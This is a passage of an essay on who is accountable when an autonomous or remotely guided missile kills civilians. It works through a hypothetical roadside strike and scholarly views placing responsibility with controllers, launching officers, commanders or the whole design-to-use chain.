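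Elish writes about civilian accidents and public blame in America, not military law, so her cases cannot show how an inquiry into a missile strike would turn out. But the controller is in a similar position to the safety driver, and a force that had just killed a busload of people would have an obvious motive to blame whoever was watching the screen.

A defender of the late view can reply that accountability belongs at the last effective chance to intervene, not a merely nominal one. According to ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a means of intervening. For a military controller, we should add the authority to intervene. The distinction between effective and nominal chances has independent support. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) reports wide agreement that control must mean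 more than a possible abort at the final moment. Asaro had already argued that people who must decide in a rush bear less responsibility, although they must still account for their actions, and that it is irresponsible to design or use systems that put them in that position.

On this reply, the controller is not accountable in the case of the late bus, because the controller could not have noticed the bus until it was too late. The commander and the launching officer had no reason to prevent the strike. The person accountable would then be whoever decided that one person should watch both the data link and the video, although adding a second person might not have gained enough time to divert the missile. The last effective chance may therefore be a staffing decision made weeks before the attack, and for some deaths there may be no effective chance at all.

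A further, practical difficulty is that anyone can see immediately that the controller had a screen and a working link, but it takes an investigation to establish whether the controller could have used them in time. Elish observes that people tend to blame operators immediately after a well-publicised accident. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who could not have known that anything was wrong, but by then months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

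### Forces that remove the link

Two forces could attack the same launcher, one with the re-programmable missile and its controller, the other with a fire-and-forget missile. If the early bus stops beside the launcher in both cases, the first force's controller has to explain 30 seconds of inaction. The second force's last chance to intervene was at launch, when there was no bus and everybody acted reasonably on what they knew. If accountability attaches only to the last chance, a force can protect its people from blame by buying weapons that nobody can stop.

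The obvious reply is that somebody must answer for the decision to remove the link, or never to fit one, whether or not the law requires attacks to be cancellable. Asaro calls it "unethical, irresponsible, and immoral" to intentionally design systems that lack accountable agents. O'Connell's proposal to refit ballistic missiles similarly assumes that states should add a missing abort function, not use its absence as an excuse. The same reply applies to a force that fits a link but leaves the screen unattended, or that lets only a general abort the strike when nobody can reach the general in time.

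Some officials will have a good reason for leaving out a recall link. A link gives the enemy something to hack, as MacIntosh points out, and the Pentagon had to weigh cost and new vulnerabilities when it considered one for LOCAAS. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that forces can keep responsibility clear without live oversight if they set limits on the weapon's operation and targets beforehand. An official who left out the link because an enemy could have seized the missile through it therefore has a much stronger justification than one who wanted to save on controllers. A commander who had both kinds of missile available and chose to fire the one without a link at a target beside a public road would have more to explain than either official.

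Even so, the official and the controller are accountable for different things. The controller could have saved these particular passengers, while the official, who acted years earlier and could not have known about them, is accountable only for making deaths like theirs more likely. Anyone who accepts the reply already holds people accountable for a risk they took before the facts were known, and a commander who authorises a launch takes the same sort of risk.

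## The view that accountability belongs at the decision to fire

A gunner who fires a shell at a distant position takes a risk without knowing all the facts and cannot call the shell back. But the gunner knows roughly where it will land, how far its fragments will spread, and that somebody might walk into the area during its flight. If the shell kills a passer-by, we ask whether it was reasonable to fire. People who place accountability at the decision to fire apply the same test to autonomous weapons. The person who activates the weapon intends an attack, knows or ought to know the weapon's limits, and starts a process whose risks a competent person can estimate in advance.

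The Americans who first used homing torpedoes also could not stop one that followed the wrong propeller, so they had to check for friendly vessels before firing. Providence points out that the AMRAAM missile has a human in the loop only if we count the pilot's decision to release it, which on this view is the decision that matters. Wood argues that if control had to continue until impact, there would be something inherently wrong with laying anti-tank mines, launching fire-and-forget missiles and firing long-range artillery, which he thinks is clearly false. He adds that a soldier who shoots blindly into the air cannot say where each bullet will land, but still controls the gun and is using it with gross negligence. Unpredictable results are then a reason to question the person who fired.

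Somebody usually has time to think before the launch, unlike in the last seconds of the flight. Judging people by the decision to launch also reduces the role of luck in blame. If two officers launch identical missiles on identical information, and a bus stops beside only one of the targets, both took the same risk and should get the same verdict.

### Judgement exercised before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the legal version of this view. They accept that machines will not soon be able to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, but they think people can do the weighing earlier. Someone could program a weapon with a limit on the civilian harm to accept for destroying one tank. Their example is one civilian per tank, which they consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. The weapon would call off an attack or request guidance if the expected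 harm exceeded the limit. If a commander thought that destroying a tank did not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, and could not change the limit, the commander would have to refrain from using the weapon.

Schmitt and Thurnher therefore call the order to send the weapon into battle the "decisive juncture". An inquiry would examine how much of its surroundings the weapon could assess, how accurately, how fast those surroundings were changing, and whether the settings suited them. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) responds to a similar argument by objecting that machines transform the role of human decision-makers even if the machines decide nothing themselves. A commander who sets the one-civilian limit, for example, makes a judgement about tanks in general, whereas a soldier at the scene can consider a particular tank and the people near it.

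The most systematic account of what a person can settle beforehand comes from Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, who collected proposals published between 2013 and 2021 and arranged them in the order of a military attack. At the centre is the "Deployer", the person who ultimately decides to use the weapon. The Deployer must first understand the weapon, the place, and how the weapon will behave there. Next comes the choice of weapon, which Kwik considers the most powerful form of control because the Deployer can reject the autonomous weapon altogether. A Deployer who does use it can then limit what it may do:

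| Limit | How the Deployer can set it | In the missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Restrict what the weapon may attack, and with which munition | Rocket launchers only |
| Area | Give coordinates that the weapon must stay within | A small area around the launcher's last known position |
| Time | Restrict how long the weapon may operate | A few minutes of searching after arrival |
| Surroundings | Keep civilians out, for example by closing a road | Probably impossible on a road the enemy holds |

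A commander who does not fully understand a weapon's software can partly make up for this by confining the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter time. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving but enemy tanks may still be out.

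Kwik thinks this framework also answers the worry that nobody can be accountable for what an autonomous weapon does. Blame usually requires both a state of mind and a causal link to the harm. A programmer may have the knowledge but be too remote from the attack, while a commander is closer but may plead that nobody could have foreseen the malfunction. That plea is much weaker if commanders must learn how the weapon behaves before using it, and by choosing and limiting the weapon, they provide the causal link. The argument works well for holding a reckless commander accountable, but less well in the case of the bus passengers. The commander could have set every limit sensibly, and the missile would still have mistaken the bus for a launcher in a place where one was expected.

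Kwik leaves open whether the Deployer also needs a live link to the weapon, because the proposals conflict on that point. Duncan MacIntosh gives the fullest argument that a link can be unnecessary and sometimes harmful.

### MacIntosh's case against reconsidering

MacIntosh divides the demand for a late human decision into three questions about an autonomous weapon that has followed its program and is about to kill. Should somebody always revisit the decision to let it kill? Should they reverse that decision in this particular case? Who should do any reconsidering, a person or the weapon? MacIntosh thinks revisiting a decision can make things worse, even though the person can always leave it as it was.

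He assumes that whoever launches the weapon has morally acceptable goals, uses the best available information and chooses the action with the highest moral expected utility:

*Moral expected utility of an action = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × moral value of the outcome)*

On this approach, a chance to recall a missile is worth having only if the deaths it is likely to prevent outweigh the harm from mistaken recalls and from the recall system itself.

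In the simplest of his cases, a commander may expect to understand the situation best at launch and to face confusion or temptation later, and so may resolve in advance not to recall the weapon. In the missile strike, the commander might fear that a controller watching blurred video would mistake a military lorry for a bus and lose the only chance to destroy the launcher before it fired. This case needs no unusual circumstances, but it depends on people judging better at launch, which will be true of only some attacks.

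In other cases, a later benefit justifies an immediate horror. MacIntosh's example is the traditional defence that bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki saved more lives than it took. He does not endorse that account of why the United States dropped the bombs, but says that if it were right, nobody should have recalled the planes by radio. Readers who think it wrong to kill civilians for such a purpose will see the example as an argument for a recall.

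Deterrent commitments work differently, because a threat to strike unless the enemy meets a demand may succeed only if the enemy believes nobody will back down. If the enemy still refuses, carrying out the threat may seem pointless, but MacIntosh thinks a rational agent should do it anyway, because the advantage came from adopting a strategy that included carrying it out. He acknowledges that many philosophers reject this. A weapon that nobody can recall makes the threat credible without relying on anyone's resolve, and the extreme version is a doomsday machine that retaliates automatically. These cases matter for nuclear strategy but hardly apply to the rocket launcher, where nobody has made a threat that depends on the missile being unstoppable.

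MacIntosh also wants to protect the operators who carry out the killing. He imagines a firing squad of drone operators who each launch a drone at the same target. If they could find out whose drone would probably kill the target, each might recall theirs in turn, until nobody carried out the killing or one operator was left to bear the guilt alone. Keeping the operators ignorant would spare their consciences, but then none of them would be watching for a bus driving into the strike area.

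MacIntosh cares more about getting the right decision than about whether a human or a machine makes it. A machine may be faster, and he would let it reconsider if it could detect morally important changes and adjust. In the late bus example, the controller notices the bus too late, but software on the missile that recognised it within 2 seconds would leave 23 seconds, and the missile needs only 10 to turn away. The missile in the example has no such software, and building it would require engineers to anticipate buses as well as launchers.

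### What new facts give back to O'Connell

MacIntosh concedes that a person who launched a weapon for good reasons can discover during its flight that the facts are different. Learning that many more people will die than the commander predicted is a reason to reconsider the attack, and it can even be obligatory to stay alert for such discoveries. If nobody can recall the weapon but it will take a long time to arrive, there may be a duty to warn the target. MacIntosh distinguishes these discoveries from a change of heart. If the commander knew at launch that pity would later tempt somebody to call off the attack, feeling that pity is no reason to reconsider.

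Accepting this means accepting much of O'Connell's position, that a person must make the final decision to kill close to the time of impact. The bus is the kind of new fact MacIntosh has in mind. He would presumably agree that a controller who sees the early bus should divert the missile, and that somebody should have been watching.

MacIntosh still rejects her general rule, because he would allow weapons that nobody can recall if the expected benefits were high enough, and would let a machine make the final decision. He would also disagree with Leveringhaus about the launcher's crew asleep on the ground. If the commander had already considered that the crew might look helpless and decided to attack anyway, MacIntosh would see no new fact to justify waiting.

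The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work suggests the objection that a person may learn something moral from facing the act of killing, and come to find any death more horrible than they had thought. MacIntosh replies that some killings will predictably teach us nothing new, and that we can learn from other killings afterwards by studying film or interviewing witnesses and relatives. Learning afterwards may improve later decisions, but it cannot help the people already killed.

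His concession is also in some tension with his case about planning. A commander who fears confusion has a reason not to let the controller interfere, but the controller has to be watching to see the bus. One solution is to decide before launch which facts would justify a recall. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the directives patients use to decide about medical treatment ahead of time. Under such a directive, the controller might have to send the missile out to sea if a civilian vehicle stopped within 100 metres of the launcher, and otherwise leave it alone. The commander would have hours to decide what justified a recall, and the controller would only have to recognise the vehicle and act. But the controller would have to answer for following the directive, so some accountability would still attach after launch.

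### Hacking, jamming and speed

MacIntosh's practical objection to late control is that hackers might use a recall link to pervert the weapon's mission. US Strategic Air Command had a similar worry about nuclear missiles. According to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, which quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, it refused to fit operational missiles with the remote destruct mechanism used in flight tests, because the Soviets might have found a way to detonate them all in mid-air.

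The physicist Sherman Frankel thought engineers could solve this problem. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), he proposed giving each missile a random code that would destroy it. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts during its flight, an enemy guessing at random would have about a one in 43 million chance of success. Theft of the codes was a more serious danger. Frankel proposed splitting them among several sites to reduce the risk, but admitted that nobody could guarantee to eliminate it. For cruise missiles, he suggested that the order could also disarm the warhead and send the missile to an uninhabited place.

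Frankel's calculation covers only guessing, not other ways of breaking into a modern weapon. But his design suggests that the strength of the hacking objection depends on what the link can do. An enemy who broke into the link could turn the missile on somebody else if the link accepts new targets, but could only stop the missile if it accepts nothing except an abort order. Losing a whole nuclear arsenal that way would be a disaster, but losing one missile aimed at a rocket launcher might be acceptable for the chance to spare a bus.

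Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a weapon which depends on an operator becomes useless once the enemy jams the link. This is a good reason not to make every attack wait for a person's approval, but a weaker reason to leave out an abort link, because the designers could let the missile continue when the link failed. Jamming would then make it no worse than a fire-and-forget missile. If the designers made it turn away instead, the enemy could defeat it with a jammer.

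*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that autonomous military systems may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene, and treats this as a special concern for defence organisations. Schmitt and Thurnher see the same conditions as reasons to adopt such weapons, since a force that waits for its operators may lose the initiative. The retired US Air Force general David Deptula develops this argument in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, citing torpedoes, the AMRAAM and the Javelin anti-tank missile as evidence that weapons which guide themselves after launch are already widespread. He expects autonomous weapons to identify targets more reliably than tired or frightened people and to strike more accurately, so that forces can use smaller explosives, or none. As a commander over northern Iraq, he ordered attacks with inert bombs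 on air defences that the Iraqi military had placed near protected sites. He also argues that a strong force could deter wars and that faster attacks could shorten them.

Most of these benefits do not require giving up a late chance to intervene. A missile can be accurate and still accept an abort order. Deptula's argument about speed is more relevant because, as MacIntosh also says, a weapon that pauses for approval may miss its target. But a missile need not slow down if its controller can stop the attack without having to approve it first.

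### What the launching officer must answer for

On this view, the launching officer answers for the passengers' deaths, and an inquiry judges the officer on what he or she knew at launch, when there was no bus and the target looked lawful. If the officer knew what the software could recognise and had good reason to expect the road to stay clear, or to trust the arrangements for watching it, the officer has a full explanation and deserves no blame. An officer who had ignored a report that buses regularly stopped there would have a much worse explanation.

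The officer's accountability depends on what the officer decided, since the commander had authorised the attack. Roff and Moyes hold that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is happening, is not real control. Kwik uses the term "Deployer" for whoever ultimately decides to use the weapon. If the officer received only coordinates and an order, the commander is the Deployer and is mainly accountable for the launch. If the officer chose the missile and set the search area, the officer bears much more of the accountability.

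A strict version of the view treats the early and late buses alike, because the facts at launch were the same. It therefore gives no grounds for holding accountable a controller who noticed the early bus in time and did nothing. This result is hard to accept. MacIntosh's concession about new facts avoids it, but only by allowing that someone besides the launching officer may also be accountable.

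This view works better for the fire-and-forget missile, where looking only for a failure after launch would excuse everybody, because nobody could stop the missile by then. Investigators of the launch would ask why the officer fired a missile that could not be stopped during a flight of almost two hours at a target beside a public road. Not knowing what would be on the road at impact does not excuse an officer who knew at launch that what was on the road could change.

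### When the facts go stale

The longer a weapon travels or searches, the less a commander can infer from the facts at activation about the people it may kill. Schmitt and Thurnher consider this a critical issue. A commander may rely on a study of when civilians usually pass through an area, but that pattern can change before the weapon attacks. The more time has passed since anyone last adjusted the weapon, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. They add that commanders who expect jamming should recognise that launch is probably their last chance to exercise judgement.

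MacIntosh says that the difference between a weapon that strikes seconds after the decision and one that strikes days or years later is "merely one of degree". The degree can be large, as a simple model shows. Suppose that civilians arrive near possible targets independently of one another, at a steady rate *r* per square kilometre per hour. If a weapon searches an area *A* for a time *T*, then:

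*Chance that at least one group of civilians arrives = 1 − e^(−r × A × T)*

At an invented rate of 0.02 arrivals per square kilometre per hour, the chance of at least one arrival during a two-hour search of 5 square kilometres is about 18 per cent. A six-hour search of the same area raises it to 45 per cent. Not every arrival leads to a death, but each one makes the commander's original information wrong.

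The defenders reply that people can limit both area and duration before launch. In the model, halving both for the two-hour search cuts the chance from 18 to about 5 per cent. Kwik similarly advises commanders to weigh the benefits of a longer operating time against the growing risk of failures and unintended results. Wood thinks precautions should become more extensive as the delay grows, and suggests that a weapon could switch itself off an hour after launch. MacIntosh applies this reasoning to landmines too. He objects that armies lay them without a plan to deactivate them, although everybody can predict that this will be necessary when the fighting ends.

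Deptula sees an advantage in long loitering times, because an uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for longer before attacking. The extra time is useful if the aircraft's sensors, or somebody watching through them, can recognise what matters to the decision to attack. Another hour of circling would not help a Harpy avoid harming civilians near its target, because its sensors cannot detect them.

Limits therefore solve part of the problem, but they make the weapon less useful militarily. A rule that a missile must strike within 30 minutes of launch would stop the ship from attacking a launcher 1,600 km away, because the missile covers only about 440 km in that time. Without such a rule, a tight limit on the search would still leave almost two hours of flight in which the facts could change. No limit on area would exclude a bus that stops beside the launcher.

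The officer may still be right to launch from that distance if a controller will be watching the road and can divert the missile. But then the launch is reasonable only because the controller is supposed to do that job later, just as the officer's confidence in the software depends on work that engineers and testers did years before.

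## The view that accountability is spread over the weapon's whole life

Some lawyers and military writers conclude that people exercise control over a weapon throughout its life rather than at any single moment, so each person should answer for their own decisions, from design to use. By the time the officer launches the missile at the rocket launcher, other people have settled most of what the missile can do. An engineer decided what the software would recognise, testers decided that it worked well enough to use, and the commander chose the target and the search area. The officer can only fire or refuse, and the controller can only divert the missile if a problem shows up in time.

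In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, international law specialist Lena Trabucco makes the case for this view with a hypothetical strike. An AI-equipped Reaper drone finds enemy fighters in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends its operator a request for permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating and has neither approved nor rejected the request. With one second left, the drone fires, killing six noncombatants.

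Trabucco expects the public to ask whether the operator had meaningful control, and she thinks this is the wrong question. A planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, and designers had built it so that it could fire without an answer. If they had built it to hold fire until it got one, the operator's slowness would have led to a missed target instead of six deaths. The designers may also have influenced the operator's thinking. Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to a screen showing a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy than to one showing a one-in-twenty chance that it is not.

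### What developers, commanders and operators decide

Just Security's 2025 article *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides the work among three groups. Developers choose the machine-learning technique, collect and clean the training data, and design what the operator will see. If their data are unrepresentative, the weapon may repeatedly misidentify the same kind of object, no matter who fires it. The article recommends involving lawyers from the start, because otherwise engineers make decisions about legal compliance while making technical ones.

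Commanders choose the weapon and set its limits, as Kwik's Deployer does. They also have duties between attacks, such as training their units, overseeing software updates, and arranging a new legal review if an update changes the weapon substantially. They need to know how the weapon is likely to fail, but they do not need to be able to write code.

Operators guide, observe and stop the weapon, but they may be tired, overloaded or too ready to trust the machine. The article concludes that in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. It still calls them the final safeguard, but it warns states against relying on this late check and asks them to specify who exercises judgement, where and when.

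This argument is about control and does not by itself establish accountability. Trabucco separates the two, objecting to Article 36 including accountability in its definition of meaningful control, because people are held to account after an attack, when doing so can no longer affect the weapon's behaviour. Roff and Moyes would reply that people behave differently beforehand if they expect to answer for the result. Either way, the view needs the further premise that people should answer for whatever they controlled, which seems reasonable if they could have known what was at stake.

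### Certifying the weapon and the target

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks people should do most of their checking before a weapon is launched. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she compares two American mistakes. In 1994, F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the colleague on the same plane who was talking to the F-15 pilots did not know this. The pilots made the wrong decision at a late stage, under time pressure.

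The other mistake happened long before the pilot could have intervened. In 1999, an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had supplied coordinates about 500 yards from the warehouse it meant to hit, and reviewers missed the error. Teams usually plan attacks on fixed targets days or weeks ahead, and the pilot has as little say as the one in Ekelhof's example. For such attacks, Cummings thinks the most meaningful control comes when a senior official gives final approval to the target.

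She therefore proposes "meaningful human certification" in two layers. A decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it is. Manufacturers and the armed forces must also prove, through rigorous tests, that the weapon outperforms people in similar circumstances at identifying targets, responding to unexpected events and following the rules of engagement. She would also end the American policy of indemnifying manufacturers against battlefield accidents. In 2019 she thought that the Tomahawk passed this test for fixed, well-mapped targets, but that weapons relying on machine learning did not for moving targets. The technology has since improved, but her proposal does not depend on that verdict, because a better weapon could pass the same test.

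The missile in the hypothetical strike might find launchers better than any pilot and still fail, because it cannot respond to a bus. Whoever certified it for use beside public roads would have to explain that decision. But certification would not have protected the embassy, since officials had approved that target too. Cummings accepts this but says the line of accountability for such a mistake is at least clear.

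### Devitt's advance control directive

A certified weapon may still be wrong for a particular mission. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, designed the advance control directive to settle beforehand what a weapon may do on missions that nobody can supervise properly. In *Meaningful human command*, she describes three kinds of work that are too hard for a human to supervise. A swarm does too many things at once, a cyber defence acts too fast to follow, and an underwater surveillance drone does so little for so long that its supervisor stops paying attention.

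Devitt's model is the advance care directive, which emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. Its authority depends on how the patient reached the decision, so a directive that follows long conversations with a medical team carries more weight than one that follows a single talk. Similarly, Devitt holds that a commander who receives only partial information, chosen to serve somebody's agenda, is not morally responsible for the directive. In that case, an inquiry should turn to whoever briefed the commander.

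The military version would work roughly like this:

1. Assemble a team. The commander works with lawyers, technical and operational experts, and specialists in simulation and decision-making.
2. Rehearse the mission. The team runs it in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a fast system and speeding up a slow one. It can also corrupt the sensor data or delay messages to see what goes wrong.
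3. Set the terms. The commander decides what the weapon may do, what it must not do, and when doing nothing would be wrong. One of Devitt's examples is an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat and could help, but would reveal its position.
4. Write and sign the directive. It describes the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it suits, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It also separates functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised. The commander who prepared it signs, and more senior commanders must understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the weapon.
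5. Operate and review. The weapon compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, acts within its limits and keeps a record, which the commander receives once communications resume.

For slow missions, Devitt would also condense the log so that a supervisor sees only the important events. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, already sails by itself and passes control to a remote operator when it needs to avoid a collision.

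Devitt concedes that in medicine there is "a wealth of evidence" that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in advance. War is no easier to predict. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. This answer is more convincing for a torpedo sent to disable a ship, one of her less controversial examples, than for a missile aimed at a roadside.

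Even so, a rehearsal would have been useful before the missile strike. The team would have learned that noticing a bus, sending the order and diverting the missile take 30 seconds in all, so nobody could save a vehicle that arrived less than 30 seconds before impact. A late bus would then have been a foreseeable risk, and the commander could have added a second person to watch the video, chosen another weapon, or accepted responsibility in writing for the 30-second gap.

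### Command instead of control

Adam Hepworth and colleagues (2026) borrow Devitt's phrase for the title of their chapter, *Meaningful human command*, but mean something looser by it. They start from mission command, a practice that goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. The commander states the mission's purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would treat an autonomous machine as one of those subordinates. Devitt's commander approves a set of actions for scenarios that a team has rehearsed, whereas theirs lets the machine decide how to act in situations that nobody listed.

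In their example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, and tells it to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives.

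Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative a commander would expect from a good soldier, but it would be alarming in a weapon. A commander can approve a detour when it is half finished, but if a weapon attacked outside its orders, later approval would not help the people it killed. Anyone applying this model to weapons would first have to decide which limits a machine may never relax, even when it loses contact.

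A proposal for American policy keeps closer to the planning room. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, complains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without telling commanders what they must do before activating one. Deveraux would fill the gap with four requirements:

| Requirement | What it would involve |
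|---|---|
| Certification | Train and certify the people who plan for and operate the weapons |
| Authority | Let brigades or battalions release the less controversial weapons, and reserve those that go deep into enemy territory for higher headquarters |
| Restrictions | Make staff complete a checklist of flight paths, areas, targets and the time a weapon may operate without human contact |
| Accountability | Investigate mishaps with technically qualified teams and record them in a database, as the Pentagon does for aviation safety |

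Deveraux thinks that when a certified staff has planned a lawful attack, the planning itself supplies the human judgement that American policy requires. On this view, what the operator can do after activation matters much less. But Deveraux also claims that people are always in control of autonomous weapons, because people design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. By that definition, every weapon would be under human control, however carelessly somebody had set its limits, so the claim is no more useful than the British minister's promise that Article 36 criticised. The planning checklist is more useful because a staff can fail to complete it properly.

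### Targets recommended by software in the war with Iran

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 provides a real case of judgements made before a weapon is fired. People ordered the strikes, so the case does not involve autonomous weapons in the strict sense, but they had help from the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the software marks possible targets in drone and satellite images for analysts to validate. It also proposes and ranks the forces that could carry out a strike, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the software could also rank targets by strategic importance and draw up new lists within minutes of a damage report.

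American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. Officers were supposed to review every target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people shared the work and had presumably prepared some targets before the war. Fewer people may now review each target. According to CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

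On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. The school had once been part of a military base, and Klare reports that a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show the change. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology.

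Later reporting gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline mentions only AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed.

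All of the reported causes came before the launch. Two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds, and even if a controller could have redirected them, there would have been no reason to do so without knowing that the building was a school. An inquiry that looked only at the flight, or only at the crew that fired, would probably miss what went wrong. Final human approval still matters, because a reviewer with a recent photograph might have stopped the strike. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* draws the lesson that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They also need time to do so. Former officials told Newsweek that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). If so, the people who set the pace and cut the staff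 have as much to explain as those who approved the target.

### What each person in the missile strike must explain

In the hypothetical strike, this view requires all four people to answer for the dead passengers, but for different things:

| Person | Decision to explain | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Building software that recognises launchers but not civilians | Failing to warn users of that limit |
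| Commander | Approving a target beside a road | Ignoring reports of traffic, or accepting a plan that left too little time to react |
| Launching officer | Firing when ordered | Knowing that the data link was down, or that the target information was out of date |
| Controller | Diverting the missile or letting it continue | Seeing the early bus in time and doing nothing |

Any of the four may have a full explanation. With the late bus, the controller certainly has one, and the inquiry moves on to the others. With the early bus, a controller who did nothing has much to explain, but this does not excuse a commander who ignored the traffic. With a fire-and-forget missile, whoever chose a missile without a link would answer the inquiry's questions in place of a controller.

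### The problem of many hands

The list of people to question can easily grow to include those who tested the software, updated the maps and decided how many people would watch the screens. Trabucco mentions the "many hands problem", the difficulty of saying who is responsible when so many people contribute to an outcome. The engineer can say that the commander chose the road, and the commander can say that nobody mentioned buses. The officer can say that he or she followed orders, and the controller can say that there were two things to watch at once. According to Technology and Society, one government investigation of the Black Hawk accident found 130 human errors that had helped to cause it. With so many errors, each person's can look too small to matter.

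Accountability does not have to shrink as more people share it. A controller who watches the early bus stop and does nothing has behaved just as badly even if the engineer was careless too. In practice, it can be hard to find out who was supposed to do what, but a force can settle that beforehand. Devitt's directive records which behaviour the manufacturer designed and which the commander authorised. Australia's system of control, which she uses as a model, runs from design to the decision to attack and requires an auditable trail of decisions. If the engineer had to warn users in writing that the software could not recognise civilians, the record would show whether the engineer had written the warning and whether the commander had received it.

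Supporters of the view disagree about whether one person should also answer for the whole. Hepworth and colleagues say that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, and they would secure accountability at the level of the military unit. Devitt considers letting a team share the responsibility but decides that a named commander should hold it. She notes that Australia was considering a law that would make the company liable when its software is driving a car, but she thinks war is different because a strike expresses a political intention and other states need to know whose it was. The commander could end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a defect that the manufacturer had hidden. Devitt's condition about information protects against this only if investigators can find out what the commander was told.

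Records are also of little use if nobody outside the force can read them. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that American lawmakers demanded in July the findings from the probe of the Minab school strike. More than three months later, the Pentagon had not released them. A mishap database run by the force that caused the mishaps would have the same weakness.

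The late bus is harder still, because everyone may have done their job. Suppose the engineer gave the warning, the commander read it and checked the traffic reports, the officer confirmed that the link worked, and the controller noticed the bus in the expected 15 seconds. Assigning duties at each stage makes it possible to identify anyone who neglected them, but here nobody did. Under Devitt's scheme, the commander is still accountable for having signed for the 30-second gap, knowing that a vehicle might arrive in it. Whether the commander controlled what happened to the passengers, or only accepted a risk to them, depends on what control means.

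## What philosophers mean by control, and what it implies about timing

In everyday speech, we control something if we can change what it does. By that standard, nobody controls a fire-and-forget missile after launch, and in the case of the late bus, the controller has lost control before noticing that anything is wrong. Philosophers who study moral responsibility often use the word differently, to mean the kind of influence over an action that makes a person answerable for it. Many think a person can have that influence without being able to change the outcome at the end.

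The account of control that has most shaped the debate about autonomous weapons comes from a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They wrote about ordinary human actions, and others later extended their ideas to machines.

### Control without a last alternative

In *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, Fischer (1999) distinguishes two kinds of control. People have regulative control if they have real alternatives to what they do. They have guidance control if they guide their behaviour the way people who act freely do, even if they have no alternative. Fischer holds that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

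The best-known argument for this view uses a kind of thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of voting against Black's party, the chip will make him vote for it. But Jones votes for the party for his own reasons, so the chip does nothing. Jones could not have voted differently, but he still seems responsible for his vote, because the chip played no part in it.

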